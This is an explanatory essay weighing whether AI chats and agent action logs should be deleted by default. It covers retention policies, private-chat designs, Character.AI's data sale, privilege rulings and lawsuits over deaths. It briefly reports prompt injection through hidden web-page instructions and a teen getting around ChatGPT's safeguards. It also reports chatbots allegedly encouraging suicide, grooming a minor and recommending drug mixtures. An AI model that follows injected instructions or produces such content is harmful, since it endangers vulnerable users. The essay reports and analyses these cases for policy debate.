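# Disappearing AI chats and retained agent logs: whether AI assistants should delete their records by default

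## The records that AI chats and AI agents create

A disappearing message is one that an app deletes from both the sender's and the recipient's devices after a set time. Snapchat popularized the idea in the early 2010s with photos that vanished after a friend viewed them, and Signal and WhatsApp later added message timers. AI companies now offer a similar feature, which OpenAI and Google call a temporary chat and Anthropic calls an incognito chat. The conversation stays readable for a short time, then disappears, and it never appears in the user's list of past chats.

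The same assistants have also begun to act as agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. When an agent sends an email or spends money, it leaves records that someone may need if the task goes wrong. Whether an AI assistant should delete its records by default therefore depends on the type of record. A single request can produce half a dozen or more records, which are not all stored in the same place or set to expire at the same time.

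### How disappearing messages work

According to Snap (2013), the company behind Snapchat, the app's original design had the sender's phone upload a photo to Snap's servers and the recipient's app download a copy into a temporary folder. After the recipient had viewed the photo and the timer ran out, the app notified the servers, which deleted their copy once every recipient had opened it. The servers also deleted any photo still unopened after 30 days. On the phone, the app used the file system's ordinary delete instruction and did not overwrite the data, so Snap conceded that forensic tools could sometimes recover it.

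Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Its servers therefore keep no readable archive, and the deletion timer runs on the devices. *Disappearing messages for Signal* (moxie0, 2016), a post by Signal's founder, announced timers of between five seconds and a week; Signal now allows up to four weeks. The countdown starts when the message is sent for the sender's copy, and when it is read for the recipient's. With a one-day timer, a message sent on Monday disappears from the sender's phone on Tuesday, but if the recipient first opens it on Friday, it stays on the recipient's phone until Saturday.

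WhatsApp, which Meta owns and which also encrypts messages end to end, started with a longer timer of seven days. Meta's *Introducing Disappearing Messages on WhatsApp* (2020) explained the choice using the example of a shopping list, which should last while people need it and disappear when they don't. Meta's *More Control and Privacy on WhatsApp With Default Disappearing Messages and Multiple Durations* (2021) announced timers of 24 hours and 90 days and an option to apply a timer to every new chat. It compared ordinary digital messaging to having a note taker follow people around.

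Meta named that setting "default disappearing messages", but WhatsApp still kept messages by default, since nothing disappeared until the user switched the timer on. Signal likewise leaves the timer for new chats up to the user. Snapchat made deletion the default, stating "Delete is our default" on a support page from 2021.

No timer can stop a recipient from keeping a copy. Signal has said since it launched disappearing messages that they don't protect against an adversarial contact, who can photograph the screen with another camera. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Snapchat with deceiving users by promising that snaps would "disappear forever". The FTC alleged that deletion worked only in the official app, and that third-party apps with millions of downloads let recipients save any snap. Video snaps were stored unencrypted in a folder that a recipient could open by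 connecting the phone to a computer. Snapchat settled, agreeing to 20 years of monitoring by an independent privacy professional and a ban on misrepresenting its privacy practices.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, thinks the timers are worth having anyway. Gillmor describes them as an agreement between people about how long to keep a conversation, which software carries out. Friends could agree to delete old messages by hand, but negotiating that is tedious and busy people forget. Gillmor also doubts that anyone should want perfect deletion, because someone who receives an abusive message should be able to keep it and show it to a person who can help.

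Copies can also survive when no one acts in bad faith. A backup may preserve a message that both sides wanted deleted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that when someone quoted a Signal message in a reply and the original sender later deleted it, the app kept showing about 70 characters of it.

### Why an AI chat is different

An AI chat message goes to a company's server rather than a friend's phone, and in the usual design the server has to read the message to answer it. Encryption in transit does not hide the message from the company, since it protects a message from everyone except the recipient. Gillmor's point that a sender cannot control the recipient's copy therefore applies to the company, and whether the chat disappears depends on what the company does with its copy. A court can also require the company to keep it. During a lawsuit by The New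 York Times, OpenAI had to comply with an order to keep chats that users had deleted.

Snapchat deletes chats between friends by default, and Snap does not scan them to choose ads. When a user talks to My AI, the app's chatbot, Snap retains the user's messages and the bot's replies, and uses what the user shares to improve its products and personalise ads. My AI uses only the previous 24 hours of conversation to answer, so a user who notices that it does not use last week's chat could easily and wrongly assume that Snap has deleted that chat.

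According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's disappearing chats, called temporary chats, are not saved to the user's history, added to the assistant's memory or used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for a limited period for safety purposes. That period is a retention window, the time between a record's creation and its scheduled deletion. Ordinary ChatGPT chats have no fixed window. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, they remain until the user deletes them or they are deleted under an employer's or school's retention policy.

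A company is better than a friend at keeping secrets in one respect. It publishes its retention terms, and a regulator can act against it for breaking them, as the FTC did against Snapchat. Users still have to trust that the company deletes their records, because only the company can inspect its machines.

### One request and its records

A user might ask an AI agent to "find a dentist and book me for Tuesday". The closest real product for this is probably the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, which gives the model its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests using it, for example, to find an appointment at a motor-vehicle office and prepare the booking for approval.

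A dental booking would go much the same way. ChatGPT opens a few dentists' websites, by default asking permission before each new one. It reads the pages, looks for a free slot on Tuesday and fills in the form. If a site requires an account, the user signs in through a secure form that hides the password from the model. OpenAI designed the system to ask for confirmation before it commits to a booking. The user may have closed the laptop well before then, since the browser keeps running without it.

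By the time the user has an appointment, the following records may exist.

| Record | What it would hold | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The request, any follow-up questions, the confirmation | The user's account |
| Memory | "Prefers Tuesdays"; the name of the dentist | The user's account, apart from the chat |
| Provider copy | The same conversation, for some time after the user deletes it | The AI company's servers |
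| Safety copy | The conversation and a risk score, if a filter flags it | The AI company's servers |
| Training copy | The conversation, often without the user's identity | The AI company's training data |
| Action log | Each page, click, form entry and approval, with times | The AI company, or the business that runs the agent |
| Browser data | Cookies and a signed-in session | The remote browser |
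| Website records | Name, phone number, time of appointment | The dentist, or a booking service |

Deleting the chat removes it from the user's history immediately. The provider deletes its own copy later, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and both companies make exceptions for legal duties and for security or abuse. If the user uploaded a photo of an insurance card, ChatGPT may have saved it to a separate library, and deleting the chat doesn't remove it from there.

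Memory consists of the facts or summaries that an assistant takes from past chats and uses in later ones. OpenAI stores saved memories apart from the conversations that produced them, and *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove a detail, such as a fear of needles mentioned while looking for a dentist, the user has to delete both the chat and the memory. A temporary chat creates no memories, although a personalised temporary chat can use existing ones.

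If a safety filter flags a chat, which is unlikely for a request for a dentist, Anthropic keeps the chat for longer than an ordinary deleted one, and the filter's score for longer still. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google sends a subset of chats with Gemini, its assistant, to human reviewers. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before outside contractors receive them. This protects the user's identity, but deleting a chat later does not delete the reviewed copy.

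Defaults have had the most effect on whether companies train on users' chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but the others did not. The researchers relied on what the companies wrote, which they often found incomplete, and did not inspect the companies' systems.

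OpenAI trains ChatGPT on conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Even after opting out, a user who gives an answer a thumbs-up may send the entire conversation to training, because OpenAI treats feedback as a separate permission. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but deleting a chat does not change a model already trained on it.

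An action log is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, such as to open a page or press a button. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes a log of every tool call, model output and approval for one of the company's business agents.

Consumer products do not always separate this log from the chat. Google collects information about the steps Gemini takes on a task, along with screen captures from its remote browser, and offers that browser only to users who let Google save their activity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that screenshots in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work, were part of the conversation and were deleted with it. For companies that used the product, the compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions,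 so keeping every chat would not have preserved a record of what the agent did. Some overlap between the log and the chat is hard to avoid in any design, because the first input in the log is what the user typed into the chat.

Deleting the chat leaves most of the remaining records in place. The remote browser may stay signed in to the dentist's website until the session expires or the user clears it. In Gemini, deleting chats neither clears that session nor removes data that other services have received. The dentist's office will keep its record of the appointment regardless, as the user would want.

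If the agent booked the wrong Tuesday and the user had to pay for a missed appointment, though, the dentist's records would show that a booking arrived but not whether the user gave the wrong date, the agent misread it or something on the website misled the agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count an event like this, in which using an agent leads to harm, as an incident. They trace incidents to three types of cause: the system itself, its context (a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, for example) and its reasoning, as when it misunderstands a request. They recommend using activity logs, among other information, to tell these causes apart.

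### Three positions

People who want AI chats to disappear by default argue that talking to an assistant is closer to speech than to filing a document, and that nobody can steal, leak or demand a conversation that no longer exists. People who want to keep chats reply that users go back to old ones for work and advice, and that companies need them to detect misuse and improve their models. A third group argues that, whatever happens to chats, agents' action logs should be kept long enough to investigate an agent's mistakes, because those mistakes can harm people outside the conversation. Work by Ezell and colleagues lends support to this view.

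## The case for AI chats that disappear by default

The case for disappearing AI chats starts with the sensitive information people type into them. Two proposals from 2026 make this case most fully. In March, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes in France, proposed a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and other sensitive subjects. In May, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode of its assistant that keeps no transcript. Neither would make every chat disappear, so the argument for deleting chats by default has to go further.

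### Meta's reasons for Incognito Chat

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that people will get the most from "personal superintelligence", Meta's phrase for the powerful AI it wants to put in everyone's hands, only if they can raise sensitive subjects "in ways that no one else can access" (quoted in MacRumors, *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits*, 2026). The reasoning is commercial as well as moral, since someone who holds back the details of an illness or a debt will get a worse answer.

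According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, WhatsApp head Will Cathcart had heard from many users who felt "some discomfort" about giving Meta personal information, "yet they want the answers". He was referring to subjects such as health, relationships and money. In remarks reported by Quartz (2026), Alice Newton-Rex, WhatsApp's head of product, gave the more everyday example of asking how to reply to a tricky message from a friend or colleague.

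The discomfort Cathcart described is about the company, so hiding a chat from the user's own history does not relieve it. Meta made this point against its rivals in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, arguing that other apps' incognito modes "can still see the questions coming in and the answers going out". Meta's Incognito Chat runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. Meta says it saves nothing afterwards, and Zuckerberg called Incognito Chat the first major AI product with no log of conversations on a server.

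Zuckerberg contrasted Incognito Chat with other companies' disappearing chats, whose logs he said stay on their servers "for many months", according to The Dallas Express' *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat With Meta AI Promises Privacy*. That overstates the usual difference. MacRumors reported that temporary chats are kept for up to three days by Google and 30 days by OpenAI, although a court can order a company to keep them longer, as happened in the New York Times case.

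Meta's statement that messages "disappear by default" applies only to incognito chats, which the user has to choose. Its privacy policy allows it to use ordinary AI chats to personalise content and ads across its services, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Meta excludes conversations about some sensitive topics, such as health, politics and religion, from ad personalisation. King and colleagues, reading the policies of May 2025, listed Meta among the companies that keep chats indefinitely. A user who asks Meta AI about a loan without first opening an incognito chat therefore gets none of the protection that Meta advertises.

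One design principle in Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) is that using Meta AI in WhatsApp must be optional, and so must any feature that uses Private Processing, the sealed system that Incognito Chat runs on. That is a good rule for people who want no AI in their messages, but it doesn't explain why people who do use Meta AI should have to ask for the private version.

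### What Sealed Mode would store

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies, help pages and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. The study relies on what the companies publish and does not audit their systems. Christakis found no "landscape of abuse" but concluded that users' protections depend mostly on promises that companies can revise or qualify.

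Sealed Mode would replace some of those promises with limits built into the product. Christakis wants each provider to offer at least one clearly labelled mode for sensitive subjects, beginning with health and wellbeing. Users who entered it would not have to find any other settings. As Christakis explained in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the provider would not train on these conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it would have to define in advance. It would also delete the conversations quickly, show no ads in this mode, and be barred from using what people wrote there to choose ads elsewhere.

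The lane could still build a profile of the user, which the user could read and delete but the ordinary chatbot could not draw on. The profile might record that someone takes blood-pressure tablets, but the ordinary chatbot would not use that fact when the person asked for holiday ideas. Employees would not routinely read sealed chats, but they could open one under set criteria. The company would also keep unalterable logs of staff access, so an auditor could later check who had opened a chat and why.

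Christakis insists on the difference between Sealed Mode and an incognito tab. A temporary chat mainly reduces what the user will see later, whereas Sealed Mode restricts what the company can do with the conversation. Its protection is still weaker than what Meta claims for incognito chats, which Meta says nobody can read. Sealed Mode lets company staff open a conversation in exceptional cases, so the company must have some way of reading it. Christakis calls for "cryptographic hardening" but does not specify an architecture, citing Meta's Private Processing and Apple's Private Cloud Compute as evidence that something of the kind is feasible. Apple's system handles AI requests on servers that Apple says are designed to be unable to retain them.

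### From intimate questions to a protective default

Neither proposal would make all chats disappear by default. The argument for doing so is roughly that people tell chatbots intimate things, a stored record can reach others, and few people change their settings, so the protection has to be there from the start.

There is good evidence that people confide in chatbots. Christakis cites a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers in which 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. A conversation also reveals more than a search does. In an example from King and colleagues, a chat may disclose both that someone has HIV and that they got it from injecting drugs.

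A company can also infer an illness that the user never mentions. In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, Jennifer King, the study's lead author, imagines someone asking for heart-friendly recipes. The company's algorithm classes the person as medically vulnerable, the person sees ads for medication, and the information eventually reaches an insurer. The scenario is hypothetical, and the insurer is its most speculative part. But ChatGPT can already use past chats to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads there in February 2026 for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to Christakis, ad personalisation is on by default and, if memory is also on, draws on past chats and stored memories.

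The next step in the argument is that a stored record can reach other people, and several kinds of evidence of uneven strength support it. Staff access is the best documented, because the companies' own policies allow it. King and colleagues also recount that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

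The same researchers report that OpenAI let search engines index chats that ChatGPT users had shared with someone, and stopped only after a public backlash. Those users had chosen to share their chats, though presumably not with anyone who happened to search for them, so this is weak evidence about the security of private histories. But it shows that a company can expose stored chats through an ordinary product decision, without an attacker.

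### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, is the clearest example of how a stored record can pass to a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chats up for auction with the rest of the business. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors.

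The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to intervene. According to their filing, the chats include sexual exchanges and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat would come with the user's profile and IP address, plus a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Anthony Brown, Maryland's attorney general, complained that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears", in a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

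Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The states argued that nothing in the proposed deal would bind the buyer to that policy or make it honour requests to delete data. The only bidder disclosed at that stage was a company formed in Delaware the day before Character.AI picked it, and its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm was behind the bidder.

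In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. If the court approves the sale, user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The new owner will then hold chats that roughly 19 million American adults wrote under a promise made by a different company.

Christakis regards the no-sale commitments of the five large providers as genuine, and none of them is bankrupt. The case still matters because a promise may not outlast the company that made it, and a user cannot know in 2026 who will own a chatbot in 2036. A regulator could ban such sales or bind buyers to the old policy, as the attorneys general want, without requiring deletion, but deletion protects users even if the regulator loses.

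Deleting chats by default would also have deprived many of these users of the archive they came back for, the same one the states want to protect. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that people talk with the same characters for weeks or months, and that the product is built on those continuing conversations.

### Chats as evidence against the people who wrote them

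Stored chats can also end up in court. Attorney-client privilege usually lets people keep confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court if they were seeking legal advice. Many people now ask a chatbot the same questions first.

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that this protection did not extend to a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used the chatbot to work through a possible defence and later shared the results with lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations and disclose them to the authorities. He also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because Heppner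 had acted without a lawyer's instructions.

The law is not settled. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff hand over material from ChatGPT. The plaintiff was self-represented, so the work-product doctrine covered the material.

Some industry leaders have suggested an "AI privilege" that would protect sensitive chats much as the law protects conversations with a lawyer. Christakis replies that companies cannot credibly ask courts to keep out of conversations that the companies themselves read, reuse and sell advertising against. *Heppner* gives this objection some practical support, because the judge relied on the provider's terms. A sealed design might remove that ground for denying privilege, but a court could still deny it because Claude is not a lawyer.

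Deletion protects people by removing the record that privilege would otherwise have to keep out of court, but it has to reach every copy. Investigators found Heppner's exchanges on devices they had seized from his home, so deleting Anthropic's copy would not have been enough.

### Why the setting matters

The case for deleting chats by default depends on people not reliably choosing a private mode before typing something private. If they did, offering one would be enough. The evidence that they don't is mostly indirect. King and colleagues note that consumers rarely read privacy policies, and that OpenAI's relevant terms were spread over at least six documents. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Neither figure measures how many people change a setting, and someone who has never read a policy might still press a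 button marked "incognito".

The companies' own behaviour is stronger evidence. Until September 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, and then it reversed the default. The change would have brought in little data if most users chose their own settings. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees to include them, so the companies can evidently operate with the protective default where customers have the power to insist on it.

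Even users who find the right control may have to give up saved chats to use it. In Gemini, switching off the "Keep Activity" setting stops broader reuse of chats but generally also stops the app from saving them, so a user who wants to return to a half-finished letter has a reason to leave it on. Christakis describes this as a forced trade-off between privacy and basic convenience.

All this supports protecting the user by default, which a company can do without making chats disappear. King and colleagues recommend that companies filter personal information out of chats by default and train only on the chats of people who opt in. A company could do both and still keep every conversation in the user's history.

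### An option, a default and an unreadable chat

Supporters of disappearing chats tend to treat three separate claims as one: users should have the option of a disappearing chat, chats should disappear unless the user keeps them, and the company should be unable to read chats, however long they last. Meta's launch announcement combines these claims in one sentence, which describes conversations that even Meta can't see and that disappear by default.

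The intimate things people type are reason enough to offer disappearing chats as an option, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already do. Someone about to ask about a lump or an affair usually knows the question is sensitive and can choose that option. But it doesn't help people who realise too late that their question was sensitive, or who never realise it, like the person asking for recipes in King's example.

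Those failures, together with inertia, are the best argument for a disappearing default. The risk that chats will be sold, leaked or subpoenaed also supports it, provided that deletion covers the provider's copy. A default that only removed chats from the user's screen would have left Character.AI's archive intact. Opinion surveys give the default less support than its advocates might hope. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, cited by Christakis, 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store health information. That is a large share, but it is less than half and concerns only health. It supports a special option like Sealed Mode better than a rule for every conversation, however mundane.

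Making chats unreadable to the company would address worries about staff access, training and advertising better than deleting them sooner. A company that keeps a conversation for 30 days can read it throughout that time, and what it does with the conversation depends on its policy. Earlier deletion shortens this period but doesn't eliminate it. If the company never has access to readable text, how long the text exists matters much less.

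An unreadable design, however, does little to protect a user whose partner picks up their unlocked phone. Disappearing messages help in that case, and The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* counts this as one of the advantages of Meta's product. Incognito Chat combines both features as an option. Meta's arguments for it are strongest on unreadability and hardly address whether ordinary chats should disappear too.

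### Users who want their chats back

One objection is that people like having their old conversations. Meta's Incognito Chat saves no history, so someone tracking symptoms over several weeks or working through a plan to pay off debts would have to explain everything again each time. Losing that history is most inconvenient in some of the same areas where the case for privacy is strongest. Axios makes a similar point about Apple, whose private system limits how much history the company can use for personalisation, and suggests that many people may find a personalised chatbot worth the loss of privacy.

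Advocates of a disappearing default can point out that users could still save a conversation they want to keep, just as they can now delete one they don't. But if people seldom change settings, as the argument from inertia assumes, many will also fail to save a chat that they later want, and nobody can restore it. Supporters therefore have to show that an exposed chat is worse than a lost one, which is plausible for a conversation about suicidal thoughts but much less so for a half-written job application. Keeping chats for a few weeks and sending a reminder before deletion would reduce the losses, but it would also leave the chats exposed for longer.

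Christakis argues more convincingly that continuity does not require the company to have free use of the conversation. The first of the study's ten recommendations is to let people keep their full history with training switched off, without accepting longer retention in exchange. Sealed Mode applies the same idea to health, with a separate profile that keeps the useful facts after the conversation is deleted.

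Meta is moving in a similar direction with Side Chat, a planned feature that will use the sealed system to help with a WhatsApp conversation, taking its content into account. The system would be working with messages people have kept, which suggests that an assistant can use a history without its maker being able to read it. If companies could do the same for AI chats, users would have less reason to give up their history to keep it from the company. The case for disappearing chats would then rest more on the copies users hold themselves, like those investigators found in Heppner's home.

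## The case for keeping AI conversations

The case for keeping ordinary chats, in which the assistant only talks and takes no action, depends mainly on their use as evidence in lawsuits and in finding people who use a chatbot to plan harm. For families suing AI companies over a death, a surviving copy is often the best evidence of what the chatbot told their relative. Surviving copies can also hurt users, and Bradley Heppner would have been better off if no copy of his exchanges with Claude had survived. Many users also want to reopen old chats. A save button would partly meet that need, but it would preserve few chats for lawsuits, because hardly anyone would save one in case their parents later needed it as evidence.

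### Accountability for a chatbot's answers

When Meta launched Incognito Chat, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, warned of a lack of accountability for the AI's answers. He thought people's questions should stay private and saw little risk to WhatsApp's existing security. But he told the BBC, in the report republished by MyJoyOnline, that people were placing "a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray".

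The BBC also raised a concern, which it did not attribute to Woodward, that if neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a chat, it would be impossible to find evidence of whether the chat led to harm or death. A user can still photograph the screen or tell a friend about the conversation, so "impossible" is a little too strong, but someone who trusts the chatbot has little reason to do either.

Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after seeing harmful material online. When the charity urged Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, to investigate Meta's chatbots, Burrows called it "shocking that Meta failed to identify the potential harm" in its risk assessment. His complaint did not mention deletion, but it applies more strongly to a mode that keeps no transcript. If a company's own assessment can miss a danger,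 outsiders need another way to find it, and the most direct is to read real conversations. According to the BBC's *A predator in your home*, Ofcom believes that the UK's Online Safety Act covers WhatsApp's chatbot, but an investigator would have no transcript of an incognito chat to read.

### Chats as evidence in lawsuits over deaths

Megan Garcia was the first parent to sue Character.AI over a child's death. Her son, Sewell Setzer, started using the app in late spring 2023 and killed himself within ten months, aged 14. The BBC reported that his family discovered only after his death a large cache of messages between him and a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia says the messages were romantic and explicit, and that the bot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and asked him to "come home to me". Character.AI denied the allegations. It has since settled families' claims over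 harm to minors, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Character.AI held its own copy of users' chats, as the bankruptcy sale later showed, but the family could start from the messages they had found themselves. Without any record, Garcia could still have complained that the company let a 14-year-old talk to romantic characters, and described how her son had changed, but she could not have quoted the bot. She might never have suspected the app, because she had not known that he was spending hours a day on it.

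The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he took his own life. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of negligence and of selling a defective product without adequate warnings. The parents used the chat logs to quantify their allegations. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

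Those figures come from two kinds of record. The parents had the conversations, which they could use to argue that ChatGPT's replies were dangerous. OpenAI's own systems produced the 377 flags, which support the further allegation that the company could have known about the danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the parents argued OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If neither the parents nor OpenAI had the chats, the parents would have known at most that their son used ChatGPT, and would have had to guess what it told him.

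OpenAI used the same record in its defence. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company included excerpts from his chats in its court filing to give more context. OpenAI also accused the parents of choosing the most disturbing passages and ignoring "the full picture", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Dead Teen Violated TOS When He Used ChatGPT*. Whether or not that defence succeeds, a company that faces a partial or mistaken account of a conversation has a good reason to want the full record.

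The third case shows the value of a long record. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, the same week that Meta launched Incognito Chat. PPC Land reported that their 57-page complaint came with screenshots of his chats from April 2023 until the morning he died. The parents allege that on that last day ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of substances and suggested another drug to add, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

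The oldest screenshots matter too. ChatGPT at first refused to advise Nelson on drug use and warned him of the consequences, according to Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose* (2026). His parents say it began to give specific guidance after OpenAI released the GPT-4o model in 2024. They can therefore allege that a change to the product made it more dangerous, a more serious claim than that it once gave a bad answer. A 30-day history would have contained the final advice but none of the early refusals. Without any history, a toxicology report could have shown what Nelson took, but not whether ChatGPT had suggested it.

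When Incognito Chat launched, MacRumors noted that lawsuits against OpenAI have involved chat logs that the plaintiffs recovered, and without which they would have had far less evidence. The logs show what a chatbot wrote, but they do not settle the cases, because a court still has to decide whether the person would have died anyway, and both sides can quote the logs selectively.

It is also hard to say how many people would need such evidence. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia and for Nelson's parents, estimates that about 250 people have contacted Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, since May 2024 about harm they blame on chatbots. Because these people came forward themselves, the figure can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people were using Meta AI. Keeping everyone's chats would mean storing an enormous number of private conversations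 for a much smaller number of very serious cases that nobody can identify in advance.

### Patterns across many sessions

A mother in the UK told the BBC that a Character.AI chatbot had groomed her autistic 13-year-old son between October 2023 and June 2024. Early on, the bot sympathised with him about bullying at school. It later thanked him for trusting it with his feelings, then told him it loved him and criticised his parents for restricting him. The messages eventually became sexual, and the bot encouraged him to run away and seemed to suggest suicide.

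A filter that checked each message separately should have caught the last of these, but it probably wouldn't have stopped a bot from sympathising with a bullied child or thanking him for his trust. Those messages look sinister only to someone who has seen what followed, or who knows how grooming usually develops and can read several months of chats together. Jain describes a similar progression among adults who seek help from Tech Justice Law. Their use often begins with holiday plans or dinner ideas and can reach 10 to 16 hours a day at the height of a delusion.

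The same problem arises when the user is the dangerous one. Software can score every message and add up the scores for each account, so that several worrying messages in a week trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. A person then reads the earlier conversations. This step requires stored text, because a reviewer who sees only a score cannot tell a crime novelist from someone planning a crime.

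Keeping conversations also lets a company recheck them with a better classifier, the software that sorts messages by risk, if the earlier one made mistakes. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI acknowledged cases in which its classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

How long a company needs to keep chats depends on the pattern it is trying to detect. A few weeks would be enough to connect several violent chats in the same month. But the grooming that the British mother described took about nine months, and Nelson's screenshots cover more than two years. A company could keep a running risk score and delete the chats behind it, which would reveal less about most users. But then neither a reviewer nor the user could check whether the score was fair, and a family would have almost nothing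 to show a court.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI had an alert about a user, the text of the user's chats and staff who could read them, but it did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, which set off automated alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Israel National News. This is consistent with detecting risk over time, although a single message may have been alarming enough to trigger an alert. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the authorities, The Standard reported. The leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold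 of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI banned the account instead.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named her as the killer, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had judged her first account dangerous but did not connect the two in time.

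British Columbia's government argues that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that the leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report eight months before the shooting. OpenAI said it referred only imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. That worry is reasonable, since a lower threshold would also send police to the homes of people writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. But Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, has since said the company would report the same account to the police if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

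Tumbler Ridge is therefore poor evidence that keeping chats prevents violence, but better evidence that it lets people judge a company's decision afterwards. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors added 30 more in one week of September, according to The New York Times (2026). They mainly complain that OpenAI should have notified the police. If the conversations had been deleted, OpenAI could have described them vaguely, and a court would have struggled to decide whether the staff who wanted to call the police were right.

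Even so, the company that keeps a record usually decides who sees it first. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chats. In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

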